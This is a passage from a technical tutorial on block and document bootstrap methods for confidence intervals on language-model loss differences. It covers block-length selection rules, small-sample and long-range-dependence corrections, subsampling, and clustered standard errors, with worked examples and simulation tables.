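5. Calculate D and then b from the formula above, and round b to a whole number.

These weights only serve to choose b. The blocks themselves still give lag k a weight of 1 − k/b.

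Suppose the sample correlations for f = 0.5 and n = 1,000 equal the true ones: 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on. The correlation at lag 4 is the first inside ±0.11, so m is 3. Lags 1 to 3 get full weight, lag 4 gets two thirds and lag 5 one third. This gives G = 3.19, g = 2.85 and D = 10.9, so b is 12.3. This is slightly below the ideal 13.9 because the rule cuts off the tail of the correlations, but the table shows that the difference hardly matters.

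The original rule was wrong for the stationary bootstrap because Politis and White had relied on Lahiri's variance formula, in which Nordman later found an error. Patton, Politis and White (2009) then published the *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"*, which replaces a complicated integral with D = 2g². The old D was between 4g² and 7g², which made the mean block length 21% to 34% too short. The formula for circular blocks was right, but because of a numerical error, the 2004 table of theoretical lengths listed the best circular length for f = 0.7 and n = 200 as 19 instead of 13.

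Patton and colleagues also repeated the simulations, with 1,000 artificial series for each combination of f and n. These are the results for circular blocks:

| f | n | Best b | Average estimated b, relative to best | Standard deviation of this ratio | Average estimated variance, relative to true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 200 | 13 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 74% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 21 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 85% |
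| 0.1 | 200 | 2 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 800 | 4 | 1.02 | 0.34 | 94% |
| −0.4 | 200 | 6 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 113% |
| −0.4 | 800 | 10 | 1.13 | 0.37 | 106% |

Patton and colleagues conclude that the rule works "exceptionally well", which is fair for its choice of block length. But the last column shows that with f = 0.7 and 200 values, the estimated variance averages only 74% of the true variance, which makes intervals about 14% too narrow. Even the best block length underestimates the variance, and the underestimate is large when the series is short and strongly correlated.

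The cut-off lag m can also be sensitive to the settings. Politis and White show a series of 500 values with f = 0.3 for which the standard settings give m = 6. Requiring six negligible correlations in a row instead of five changes m to 12, and widening the limits slightly changes it to 1. They chose 1, since the flat-top weights work best with few lags, and recommend always looking at a plot of the correlations. arch uses 2 in the formula for the limits, while blocklength uses 1.96 by default, so in an unlucky case they could return quite different block lengths for the same data.

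Weak correlation over long distances is a greater danger for test losses. In the earlier example, the correlation is 0.02 at each of the first hundred lags and the variance inflation factor is 5. With 10,000 values, the limits are ±0.04, so the rule would typically treat all these correlations as negligible and return a length of about 3, although the best length is about 290. With 100,000 values, the limits narrow to ±0.014 and the correlations become detectable. Averaging the 10,000 values in consecutive groups of 100 also helps, because the correlation between neighbouring averages is 0.34, just outside the limits of ±0.28 for 100 averages.

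Several programs compute the corrected rule. In Python, the function optimal_block_length in arch returns one length for circular blocks and one for the stationary bootstrap. In R, the function pwsd in blocklength adapts the older function b.star. The code for b.star by Patton, Parmeter and Racine (2008) includes an example with 100,000 values and f = 0.5. For this example, b.star returns 58 for circular blocks and 50 for the stationary bootstrap, while the theoretical values are 64 and 56. For a more persistent series of the same size, it returns 288 and 252.

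Both R functions cap the block length at 3√n or n/3, whichever is smaller. For a series of 1,000 context windows the cap is 95, so blocks would have to be shorter than one of the long documents that Lufkin and colleagues used, which have about 128 windows each.

### Two methods that need no formula for G and D

Hall, Horowitz and Jing proposed in 1995 to try out block lengths on short stretches of the series.

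1. Choose a provisional block length and estimate g from the whole series.
2. Take every stretch of m consecutive values, with m much smaller than n.
3. Estimate g in each stretch with each candidate block length.
4. For each candidate, average the squared differences between these estimates and the one from the whole series. Keep the candidate with the smallest average.
5. This length suits a series of m values, so multiply it by (n/m)^(1/3).

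With n = 1,000 and m = 125, the multiplier is 2, so if blocks of 7 do best in the stretches, the method gives blocks of 14 for the whole series. The user has to choose m and the provisional length. Nordman and Lahiri found that m should grow in proportion to √n and the provisional length in proportion to n^(1/3).

Lahiri, Furukawa and Lee proposed in 2007 to measure the two errors separately and put them into the formula for b. To measure the shortfall, they estimate g with blocks of length l and again with blocks of length 2l. The shortfalls are about G/l and G/(2l), so multiplying the difference between the estimates by 2l gives G. In the autoregressive example with l = 7, the estimates average 2.433 and 2.714, and 14 × 0.281 = 3.9, close to the true value of 4. To measure the noise, they leave out one run of neighbouring blocks at a time, recalculate the estimate of g, and see how much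 it changes. This step reuses blocks that the bootstrap has already drawn, regrouping them, so it needs no further resampling.

Nordman and Lahiri compared how quickly the estimated block length approaches the best one as the series grows. If a series becomes 64 times as long, the relative error falls to about half its original size with the method of Hall, Horowitz and Jing, 30% with that of Lahiri, Furukawa and Lee, and a quarter with the Politis–White rule. No method based on the cube-root formula can converge faster than the Politis–White rule. The first two methods are general, so they are more useful for statistics such as quantiles, where G and D have no simple formula.

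The blocklength package includes the functions hhj and nppi for choosing the block length. By default, hhj scales the block length with the fifth root of the sample size, the rate for two-sided distributions, which Stashevsky recommends for symmetric confidence intervals. For the percentile interval of a mean difference, the option "bias/variance" changes this to the cube root.

### Multiples of the autocorrelation time

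A simpler approach is to make blocks several times as long as the integrated autocorrelation time, usually defined as 1 + 2 Σ rₖ. This is the factor by which autocorrelation inflates the variance of a long series' mean, used here as a length, measured in number of values.

The right block length depends on how much the bootstrap can acceptably underestimate the variance. In a strongly correlated autoregressive series, blocks c times as long as the autocorrelation time underestimate it by a fraction of about 1/(2c), which is about 17% for c = 3 and 10% for c = 5.

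Dahal, Abdelfattah and Rahimi (2026) used this approach in *Does Anchor Selection Matter in 4D Gaussian Streaming?*, a study of video rendering. They compared ways to select the control points that move a three-dimensional scene from one frame to the next, and measured each frame's image quality in decibels. The autocorrelation times were about 6 and 47 frames for two recorded scenes of 299 frames each. They used blocks of 15 and 50 frames, which they describe as safely above the correlation length.

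Blocks of 15 frames are two and a half times the shorter autocorrelation time, but blocks of 50 barely exceed the longer one, which is 47 frames. If the second scene followed the autoregressive model, blocks of 50 would recover only about 59% of the variance, and 299 frames contain only about six of them. However, Dahal and colleagues measured the autocorrelation times on image quality and then resampled paired differences between methods. Those differences may be much less correlated than image quality, or more, so the ratio of 50 to 47 doesn't determine how accurate the intervals are.

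### Calibration by simulation

The formula for b minimises the error of the estimated variance, but a confidence interval needs accurate coverage. Calibration targets coverage directly, or the false alarm rate in the case of a test.

Vera-Valdés (2026) used it in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, which examines monthly temperatures from 1970 to 2025. The study uses a relative of the block bootstrap that multiplies a fitted trend's errors by random signs, and each sign applies to ten consecutive months. The choice of ten came from simulations in which warming was steady, with errors that had the same kind of serial correlation as the real ones. For loss differences, the procedure would be:

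1. Fit a time-series model to the differences and set its mean to zero.
2. Generate thousands of artificial series of length n from it.
3. Compute a block bootstrap interval for each series with each candidate length.
4. Choose a length with which about 5% of the intervals exclude zero.

Such simulations can reveal errors that are otherwise hard to notice. Vera-Valdés's ordinary standard errors already allowed for correlation over 15 to 18 months, but in the simulations a trend coefficient still had to be 2.5 to 2.6 standard errors from zero, rather than 1.96, for the test to have a true error rate of 5%.

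For the autoregressive example with f = 0.5 and n = 1,000, a normal approximation gives coverage of about 92.0% with b = 7, 93.3% with b = 14, 93.5% with b = 28 and 92.9% with b = 56. Halving the supposedly best length, 14, lowers coverage by more than a percentage point, while doubling it raises coverage slightly. It is better to round b up than down, because a systematic shortfall in the interval's width always lowers coverage, whereas random errors in the width partly cancel out.

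The quality of the calibration depends on the model that generates the artificial series. A model that fits the correlation between neighbouring values may miss a weak correlation that extends over whole documents. The blocks chosen from the simulations would then be too short for the real text.

### Context windows, documents and the width plot

Blocks of per-token losses should also consist of whole context windows, because the losses follow a pattern that repeats in every window. If a rule gives a block length of 1,500 tokens and each window has 1,024, a block length of 2,048 is the sensible choice. This rounding is unnecessary for a series with one value per window.

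Document length sets another lower limit on block length. Suppose that all documents have L values, that correlation is constant within each document, and that it accounts for most of the variance of the mean. If blocks of length b ≥ L can start anywhere, the bootstrap underestimates this variance by a fraction of about L/(3b). This is a third if blocks are as long as a document and a ninth if they are three times as long. Wall Street Journal articles average 721 tokens, so with blocks of three 1,024-token windows the underestimate would be about 8% if the articles were equally long. For documents of 128 windows, blocks need to be 384 windows long to keep it to a ninth.

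A plot of the interval's width against b is a useful check on any of these rules. One computes the interval for lengths such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 and looks for a range where the width levels off. In the autoregressive example with n = 1,000, the typical width is 58% of the correct one at b = 1 and 93% at b = 10. It stays between 94% and 96% from b = 14 to b = 100, then falls to 89% at b = 200. This fall comes from the loss of b/n and doesn't mean that the correlation has disappeared. Single plots are less smooth than these averages, because at b = 100 chance alone changes the width by almost a fifth. If the width is still rising at the longest usable blocks, the method may not suit the series.

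Dahal and colleagues report such a check for the scene with the shorter autocorrelation time. The width of the 95% interval stayed between 0.28 and 0.30 decibels for all block lengths from 10 to 50. With 299 frames, the loss of b/n should narrow the interval by about 7% over this range. The nearly constant width therefore suggests that longer blocks still captured slightly more correlation, but too little to matter for a margin of 0.25 decibels.

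### Using the difference series and deciding in advance

Each rule should use the series that the bootstrap will resample, which is the series of paired differences when comparing two models. Correlation can be much stronger or much weaker in the differences than in either model's losses, so a block length chosen from the losses may be far too short or far too long. For 10,000 tokens from the earlier example with 101-token documents, the Politis–White rule would typically return a length of 1 or 2 for model A's losses, but the best length for the differences is about 250.

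If pieces differ in length, the estimate is a ratio of sums. Nordman and Lahiri extend the Politis–White rule to smooth functions of means, which include such ratios. In the earlier notation, the rule then uses the series Aᵢ − Bᵢ − R × mᵢ instead of the plain differences. Here R is the overall mean difference per token, so each value is how far a piece's total difference is from what its length would predict.

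Analysts should also choose b before checking whether the interval excludes zero. In a borderline case, the interval may exclude zero with blocks of 5 but not with blocks of 20. Someone who tries both and reports the significant result has a false alarm rate higher than, or at best equal to, that of the worse length alone. The same applies to equivalence tests.

A fixed rule avoids this even though it uses the same data. The correlations depend only on deviations from the mean, so adding 0.01 nats to every difference changes the verdict but not the block length. For several comparisons on one test set, one can apply the rule to each difference series or use the longest resulting length for all. Results for other lengths are still worth reporting if the main length was chosen first. Dahal and colleagues, for instance, note that none of their equivalence verdicts for the first scene changed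 when they used blocks of 50 frames instead of 15.

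## When block intervals are still too narrow

Even with a well-chosen block length, a nominal 95% interval can miss the true loss difference much more than 5% of the time. This can happen when the series contains too few blocks, when its correlation doesn't fade well before the end of the text, or when the expected loss difference changes over the course of the text.

### Too few blocks

Let K = n/b be the number of non-overlapping blocks in the series. The block bootstrap has the same small-sample error as the independent bootstrap, but with K in place of n. If the block means are independent, the estimated variance is on average only 1 − 1/K times the true variance.

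Percentile intervals also don't account for error in the estimated variance. If the K block means are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of the interval's width is about 1/√(2(K − 1)) of the width, or 24% for ten blocks. Some intervals will therefore be a quarter too narrow and others a quarter too wide. This lowers average coverage, because the narrow intervals lose more coverage than the wide ones gain.

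The table applies Hesterberg's calculation of the combined effect in small samples to K independent block means. The fourth column gives the multiplier that would replace the usual 1.96. It comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for uncertainty in the estimated variance.

| K | Average estimated variance, relative to true | Standard error of the width | Student-t multiplier | Coverage of a nominal 95% percentile interval |
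|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 35% | 2.78 | 85% |
| 10 | 90% | 24% | 2.26 | 90% |
| 40 | 97.5% | 11% | 2.02 | 94% |
| 80 | 98.8% | 8% | 1.99 | 94% |

Circular blocks have the same average shortfall but a smaller random error, about 18% of the width at K = 10, because they overlap.

Having few blocks also distorts the widening ratio. Suppose a series has 50 independent values, the same as the number of batches that Ternovtsii and Bilak resampled. With blocks of length b = 5, the expected ratio is about √(0.90/0.98) = 0.96, and with b = 10 it is √(0.80/0.98) = 0.90. The block interval can therefore be narrower than the independent one even though the values are uncorrelated. With circular blocks of five, the ratio also varies by chance by about 0.15 in either direction, so neither 0.85 nor 1.1 is evidence of correlation.

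### Corrections for few blocks

The simplest remedy, with K blocks, is to multiply the bootstrap standard error by √(K/(K − 1)) and use the Student-t multiplier with K − 1 degrees of freedom. This can change whether the interval includes zero. For the earlier series of twelve differences, four blocks of three gave a bootstrap standard error of 0.0127 nats and a percentile interval from −0.055 to −0.005, which excludes zero. Multiplying by √(4/3) raises the standard error to 0.0147. The t multiplier for three degrees of freedom is 3.18, so the corrected interval runs from −0.077 to 0.017 and includes zero.

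Chandy, Schifano and Yan (2024), in *On Sample Size Needed for Block Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, compared six kinds of block interval, one of which used the t multiplier without the factor √(K/(K − 1)). They generated 10,000 autoregressive series for each setting, with f between −0.4 and 0.4 and lengths from 100 to 3,200 values, and used block lengths of about n^(1/3) and twice that. For the mean, the t interval generally needed the shortest series to reach 95% coverage. The length needed also depended on the sign of the correlation. A bias-corrected percentile interval reached 95% with 100 values when f was −0.2, but needed 800 when f was 0.2. With f = −0.4 and 100 values, the t interval covered the true mean too often.

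Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval makes the same correction by moving the percentiles outwards. For ten values, it uses the 0.86th and 99.14th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. He reports that coverage is still poor with five values.

A studentised interval estimates the multiplier from the data. For each resample, one divides the difference between the resampled mean and the observed mean by a standard error computed from that resample's blocks. The percentiles of these ratios replace ±1.96, with the upper percentile setting the lower limit and the lower percentile setting the upper limit. The interval also corrects for skewness, and it had the best overall coverage of the seven that Hesterberg compared on independent values.

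Bühlmann cites a proof by Götze and Künsch that the error of the studentised block bootstrap shrinks almost as fast as n^(−2/3). He adds that such refinements don't always help in finite samples, and that it is hard to tell from the data when they do. They certainly fail with very few blocks. With four blocks, 4 of the 256 possible draws repeat one block four times, which makes the standard error zero and the studentised statistic infinite.

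Shao and Politis (2012), in *Fixed-b Subsampling and Block Bootstrap*, start from a different theory. The usual one assumes that b/n shrinks to zero as the series grows, so the number of blocks has no effect in the limit. Shao and Politis hold b/n fixed, for example at 0.1, and study the bootstrap p-value of the true mean. This is the share of resampled means that lie at least as far from the observed mean as the true mean does. Under the usual theory, 5% of such p-values fall below 0.05. With b/n fixed, more of them do, but their distribution depends only on b/n because the variance and correlation of the series cancel out. One can therefore correct the interval as follows:

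1. Generate many long series of independent values with a known mean.
2. Bootstrap each with the same b/n as the real series, and record the p-value of the true mean.
3. Find the value below which 5% of the p-values lie, say 0.02.
4. Report the 98% bootstrap interval of the real series as its 95% interval.

Unlike the calibration described in the previous section, this correction requires no model of the correlation. In simulations with 100 values and blocks of 3 to 16, the corrected intervals were slightly wider and their coverage was usually closer to 95%. Coverage improved most for the longest blocks. It still fell as the correlation became stronger, because blocks in a short series do not capture all of the correlation.

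### Measured coverage under strong correlation

Li, Lei and Wu (2026) tested circular blocks on much longer series in *Directional Bias in Quantile SGD and Score-Inversion Inference under Dependence*. They generated 600 artificial series for each setting and computed a nominal 95% percentile interval from 399 resamples of each series. The intervals were for the 25% quantile, the value below which a quarter of the distribution lies, rather than the mean. For series of length n, they rounded n^(1/3) up to a whole number and used blocks one, two and four times that long. This gave block lengths of 15, 30 and 60 for series of 3,000 values, and 23, 46 and 92 for series of 12,000.

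| Series | n | Shortest blocks | Middle length | Longest blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3,000 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Moving average of 2 independent values | 3,000 | 94.2% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Moving average of 12 independent values | 3,000 | 91.8% | 93.2% | 93.8% |
| Moving average of 12 independent values | 12,000 | 94.2% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Autoregressive, f = 0.8 | 3,000 | 87.3% | 89.7% | 91.0% |

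The strongly correlated series in the last row had the lowest coverage at every block length. Blocks of 15 are clearly too short for it. For the mean of such a series, the cube-root formula gives a best length of 45, and a normal approximation predicts coverage of roughly 90%, 93% and 93.5% for the three lengths. The measured coverage is about three percentage points lower at each length.

Part of that gap is probably due to chance. All three figures in the row come from the same 600 series, and each has a standard error of more than a percentage point. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with 1,600 new series, intervals built from blocks of 60 covered the true quantile 93.6% of the time. With 12,000 values and blocks of 92, coverage was 93.2%. At those rates, a nominal 95% interval would miss about 7% of the time even with a sensible block length and 50 or more blocks.

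Coverage is much worse for short series. Gilda (2026), in *tsbootstrap*, measured the coverage of nominal 90% intervals for the mean on 5,000 artificial series per setting, choosing the block length with the corrected Politis–White rule.

| Series | n | Independent bootstrap | Moving blocks | Sieve bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 200 | 89.6% | 89.0% | 88.6% |
| Autoregressive, f = 0.9 | 200 | 27.8% | 69.7% | 83.1% |
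| Autoregressive, f = 0.5, with clustered large disturbances | 500 | 65.1% | 85.2% | 89.1% |
| Long-range dependence, H = 0.9 | 1,000 | 8.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% |

For f = 0.9 and 200 values, the cube-root formula gives a best block length of 30. That leaves fewer than seven blocks, so no block length works well.

The sieve bootstrap fits an autoregressive model to the series, resamples the model's prediction errors independently, and builds new series from them instead of from blocks. It works well in the second row because those series follow such a model. Bühlmann compared the sieve and block bootstraps on the median of 512 values. The sieve was clearly better for a linear series, but for a nonlinear one it was biased and the block bootstrap did better. An autoregressive model may not fit loss differences well, since their dependence may come from topics and documents.

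### Correlation that fades too slowly

All three methods fail in the last row of Gilda's table, where the series have long-range dependence with a Hurst parameter of 0.9.

Under long-range dependence, the variance inflation factor of a mean of b values grows in proportion to b^(2H−1). A resample keeps only the correlation within its blocks, so the variance of its mean is proportional to

b^(2H−1)/n

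The width of the interval therefore grows as b^(H−0.5). With H = 0.7, each doubling of the block length b widens the interval by about 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), and the width never levels off. The correct width would require b = n, but then there is only one block, so every resample is identical.

The loss from having few blocks comes on top of this. If the power law holds exactly at every length, non-overlapping blocks recover on average this share of the true variance:

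K^(1−2H) − 1/K

For H = 0.5 this is the usual 1 − 1/K. The table gives its square root, which is the ratio of the interval's width to the correct width.

| K | H = 0.5 | H = 0.6 | H = 0.7 | H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

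When H = 0.7, the interval reaches at most 57% of the correct width, with about five blocks. A nominal 95% interval of that width covers the true mean at most 74% of the time, before allowing for the random error from using so few blocks. More data don't help, because the formula depends on n only through the number of blocks, K. When H = 0.9, the interval reaches at most 29% of the correct width, which would give a nominal 90% interval about 36% coverage, compared with the 27.1% Gilda measured.

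If H were known, one could correct the interval by multiplying its width by K^(H−0.5). Zhang, Lahiri and Nordman (2022) analyse variance estimates that include this correction in *On optimal block resampling for Gaussian-subordinated long-range dependent processes*. The corrected estimate is still too low by a fraction of about (b/n)^(2−2H) of the variance, which is 25% for H = 0.9 even with 1,000 blocks. Longer blocks increase this shortfall, so stronger dependence doesn't always call for longer blocks. For a Gaussian series with H above 0.75, the best block length grows only as n^(2−2H). Ignoring constant factors, this gives a length of 16 for H = 0.9 and a million values. If half the square of each value is added to that value, the best length grows as n^(1/2) instead, which gives 1,000.

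The correction is very sensitive to H. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues estimated H at 0.70 ± 0.09 for text. With 100 blocks, the multiplier is 2.5 for H = 0.70, 1.7 for H = 0.61 and 3.8 for H = 0.79. Their other measurements also make it doubtful whether the variance of a mean loss follows this law at all. In a test set of many independent documents, the variance can't follow it indefinitely, because losses in different documents are uncorrelated. The risk of intervals that are too narrow is greatest for a test set of one or a few very long texts.

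### What subsampling offers

Subsampling computes the statistic on every run of b consecutive values and uses the spread of the results. Bai and Taqqu (2015), in *On the validity of resampling methods under long memory*, point out that this keeps the values in their original order, whereas the moving block bootstrap joins blocks in a new order and can destroy the dependence. They prove that subsampling is valid for a broad class of series with long-range dependence whenever b grows with n but more slowly, regardless of H. Earlier results required shorter blocks for stronger dependence.

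Subsampling can also reproduce distributions that aren't bell-shaped. Under long-range dependence, the distribution of the mean doesn't approach a bell curve for some series, however long they are. *Convolved subsampling estimation with applications to block bootstrap* (2017) explains that the distribution of block bootstrap means always approaches a bell curve, so the block bootstrap fails for such series even if one corrects the width.

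For a mean, plain subsampling gives the same variance estimate as the block bootstrap, and you still need the Hurst exponent H to convert the spread of means over short runs into the spread of the mean over the whole series. Bai, Taqqu and Zhang (2015) avoid the need for H in *A unified approach to self-normalized block sampling* by dividing each sum by a measure of its own variability.

1. Keep a running total of the deviations from the overall mean, and let D be the square root of the average squared total.
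2. For each run of b values, subtract b times the overall mean from the run's sum. Divide the result by the run's own D, calculated from deviations around the run's mean.
3. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios, q₁ and q₂.
4. The interval runs from the overall mean minus q₂D/n to the overall mean minus q₁D/n.

As the series gets longer, the sum and D grow at the same rate, so H cancels. The method is valid for short-range and long-range dependence, though the user still has to choose b.

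*Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) compares subsampling with moving blocks in a related problem, estimating how much the coverage of prediction intervals varies. Under strong dependence, moving blocks of about n^(2/3) values substantially understated the variation, while subsampling gave closer estimates.

With ordinary short-range correlation, subsampling has no such advantage. Shao and Politis found noticeably better coverage with moving blocks, and Bühlmann advises against subsampling wherever the bootstrap is known to work. Dividing by D also makes intervals wider. Li and colleagues tested an interval of this kind that takes its multiplier from short-range theory rather than from subsamples. For f = 0.8 and 3,000 values, it covered the true quantile 95.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% for circular blocks, but was typically 25% wider.

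### Test sets whose difficulty changes

Suppose a test set has 500 windows of news followed by 500 windows of poems. Model A's mean loss is 0.04 nats lower than model B's on the news and the same on the poems, so it is 0.02 nats lower overall. Within each half, the per-window loss differences are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats.

Whether the block interval is too wide or too narrow depends on which test sets the result should apply to. If any other test set would also be half news and half poems, the true standard error is 0.1/√1,000 = 0.0032 nats. But almost every block lies entirely in one half, where the expected difference is 0.02 above or below the overall mean. These shifts add about (b/n) × 0.02² to the bootstrap variance. With b = 50, the standard error becomes 0.0055, so the interval is 1.7 times as wide as it should be.

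If news and poems are just two of many genres that the comparison should cover, the interval is far too narrow. The test set then provides only one value per genre, −0.04 and 0, and the standard error of their mean is 0.02 nats, nearly four times the bootstrap's figure. Even this is a very rough estimate, since the t multiplier for two values is 12.7. The solution is to test more genres or limit the conclusion to news and poems. Longer blocks or more windows from the same two genres wouldn't help.

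When the genre proportions are fixed, the remedy is to resample the blocks of each genre separately, keeping the number of windows per genre constant and letting no block cross a genre boundary. The difference between the genres then does not add to the variance. The correction for few blocks becomes more important because it depends on the number of blocks in each genre. Resampling twenty blocks together underestimates the variance by 5%, but resampling them as two separate groups of ten underestimates it by 10%.

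A change of source can also look like long-range dependence. The spurious variance grows in proportion to the block length b, so the plot of interval width against b keeps rising. Plotting the width separately for each source helps distinguish the two, because the rise disappears if the change of source caused it. If the spread of the differences changes but their mean does not, little harm is done, because the blocks represent the low-variance and high-variance parts in the right proportions.

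If the difficulty changes gradually, the text has no boundaries to keep blocks within. Bühlmann handles gradual change in 814 monthly measurements of ozone above the Swiss town of Arosa. He estimates one smooth curve for the changing mean and another for the changing spread, then subtracts the first from the data and divides by the second. He resamples the remaining values, both in blocks of 9 and 25 months and with the sieve bootstrap, and uses the curves to convert the results back into ozone levels. He was testing whether the mean and spread had changed, but the same steps would give an interval for a mean loss difference with the trend held fixed.

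If the smoothed curve follows the series too closely, it also removes the correlation that the blocks should preserve, and the interval is too narrow again. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) tests intervals for the changing mean. Independent resampling severely undercovered in all the artificial series. The block bootstrap reached nominal coverage only when the smoothing averaged over enough values, because it had no correction for small samples.

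## Resampling whole documents and using variance formulas

When a test set consists of separate documents, one can resample whole documents, which avoids having to choose a block length. Formulas can also give the standard error without resampling. The clustered standard error corresponds to the document bootstrap, and the Newey-West standard error corresponds to the block bootstrap.

### The document bootstrap

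For each document, the analyst adds up the differences between the two models' losses and counts the predicted tokens. With D documents, the procedure is:

1. Draw D documents at random with replacement.
2. Add up the loss differences of the drawn documents, and separately their tokens. A document drawn twice counts twice in both sums.
3. Divide the first sum by the second to get the mean difference per token.
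4. Repeat these steps some 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and the 97.5th percentile.

Take four invented articles:

| Article | Tokens | Total difference, A − B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | −80 |
| 2 | 4,000 | −200 |
| 3 | 1,000 | +10 |
| 4 | 3,000 | −30 |

The mean difference is −300/10,000 = −0.03 nats per token. A resample that contains article 2 twice and articles 3 and 4 once each has a total of −420 nats over 12,000 tokens, or −0.035 nats per token.

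Yu and Zhou used the whole-document bootstrap to evaluate GatedV, their change to the attention layers, at two model sizes. They trained pairs of models with the same seed, one with the change and one without. They averaged each document's total loss difference over the pairs, then drew 2,000 resamples. For the smaller model, which had 2.3 million parameters, the mean difference was −0.0206 nats, with an interval from −0.0219 to −0.0194. Each document had one window, and all windows were the same length, so the method was equivalent to an independent bootstrap of 2,048 windows.

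The interval for the larger model, −0.0255 to −0.0232, implies a standard error of 0.0006 nats. Multiplying by √2,048 gives the standard deviation of the loss differences across documents, about 0.027 nats. A normal distribution with this standard deviation and a mean of −0.0243 has 81% of its area below zero. Yu and Zhou found that GatedV had the lower loss on 81.6% of documents, so the interval agrees well with the raw results.

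These intervals are narrow compared with the variation between training runs. For the smaller model, the reduction in perplexity ranged from 0.33% to 3.74% over five seed pairs, or about 0.003 to 0.038 nats. That range is about 14 times as wide as the document interval. More test documents would not make the result of a sixth training run easier to predict.

Language researchers in other fields also resample whole documents. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, compared ways of splitting documents for a search system. They resampled documents because their 951 Wikipedia queries concerned only 184 articles. A comparison of tokenizers in the next section does the same.

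### When documents are better units than blocks

The document bootstrap keeps all of the correlation within each document. Blocks that can start anywhere cut through documents, so they have to be several times as long as a document to capture most of that correlation, which leaves far fewer blocks than documents. If the document boundaries are known and there are many documents, resampling documents is better because it keeps more of the correlation and provides more units to resample.

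This advantage depends on how the test set was built. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the sampling procedure, not correlation alone, determines the right groups. *The Exceedance Design Effect* gives the example of a reading test where the choice of groups is doubtful, with 11,873 questions on 1,204 paragraphs from 35 articles. If the test's makers chose articles and then took several paragraphs from each, the right groups are the 35 articles.

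Documents can also be related without belonging to clear groups. For instance, neighbouring reports in a newspaper archive often cover the same event. One can then resample runs of consecutive whole documents, which combines the two methods. If the documents are in random order, resampling single documents is enough.

If a program saved only the mean losses of windows or batches from a stream of joined documents, no later calculation can separate the documents that share a window, so fixed-length blocks are the practical choice. An analyst who saved the per-token losses can usually recover the document boundaries from the text.

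The document bootstrap is unreliable when the test set has very few documents. With three long books, for example, one resample in nine contains the same book three times. Resampling blocks within the books gives a more stable interval, but it covers only the uncertainty about further text from those three books, not about how the models would compare on a fourth.

Anglin measured how many groups are enough in simulations with 5 to 50 people. With about 30 texts per person, resampling people never gave 95% coverage, and with fewer than 20 people coverage was below 90%. Anglin also tested a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples people and then resamples the texts of each person drawn. With 20 people, it reached 94.7%, compared with 91.7% when all of a person's texts stayed together. (Both figures include a small adjustment for accuracies near 100%.)

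The hierarchical bootstrap does better here partly because it counts the variation within each person twice. This widens the interval by about 11% for 30 texts per person with a correlation of 0.1, which happens to offset the shortfall from having only 20 people. With three texts per person, the extra width is over 20%, and Anglin found the intervals too wide. For documents with thousands of tokens, the second step, resampling within each document, would usually add very little width and would break up the order of the tokens. The Student-t multiplier is a more dependable correction.

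### The sixty articles of WikiText-103

WikiText-103 looks large when one counts tokens. Merity and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, give these figures, which count words and punctuation marks as tokens:

| Part | Articles | Tokens | Tokens per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 28,475 | 103,227,021 | 3,625 |
| Validation | 60 | 217,646 | 3,627 |
| Test | 60 | 245,569 | 4,093 |

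An interval for the test set is therefore based on 60 articles. If the articles were equally long, the interval's half-width would be 1.96/√60 times the standard deviation between articles, or about a quarter of it. To separate two models whose losses differ by 0.02 nats, the standard deviation of the per-article differences would have to be below 0.08 nats.

Unequal document lengths increase the uncertainty further, because a few long articles can dominate the mean. If differences between documents cause most of the uncertainty, the effective number of documents is the total number of tokens divided by the size-weighted average length. In the 946 documents of *The Exceedance Design Effect*, the weighted average is 1.78 times the unweighted average. If WikiText's articles varied as much in length, 60 of them would be equivalent to only 34 articles of equal length.

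The number of articles also limits how much too narrow the independent bootstrap's intervals can be. The test set fills about 240 windows of 1,024 tokens, or four per article. If every article had exactly four windows, the equal-group formula would give a variance inflation factor of 1 + 3r, which is at most 4, so the intervals would need widening by at most a factor of 2. With 34 effective articles, the limit would be a factor of about 2.7. Both limits assume that different articles are independent.

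The small number of articles may explain why results differ between the validation and test sets. In the earlier comparison of two sparse networks, each model's loss was about 0.05 nats higher on the test set than on the validation set. If the mean losses of single articles had a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the gap between two sets of 60 articles would have a standard error of 0.055 nats, so a gap of 0.05 nats would not be unusual.

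The validation and test articles in WikiText-2, a smaller collection, are the same as those in WikiText-103 except for the vocabulary, so a result on WikiText-2 isn't an independent check. Merity and colleagues took only articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated Good or Featured, so even a correct interval applies to well-edited articles and not to Wikipedia as a whole.

GatedV's test set has about 524,000 predicted tokens, roughly twice as many as WikiText-103's, but they come from 34 times as many documents. For a fixed number of tokens, short pieces from many documents usually give a more precise comparison than long pieces from a few, but the models never use a long context.

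### Clustered standard errors

The clustered standard error measures the same uncertainty as the document bootstrap without random draws. For each document, take the sum of its values' deviations from the overall mean. The standard error is

(1/n) × √(Σ Eᵢ²)

where n is the number of tokens, Eᵢ is the sum for document i, and the sum under the root runs over all documents. For loss differences, Eᵢ is the document's total difference minus the overall mean difference times its number of tokens.

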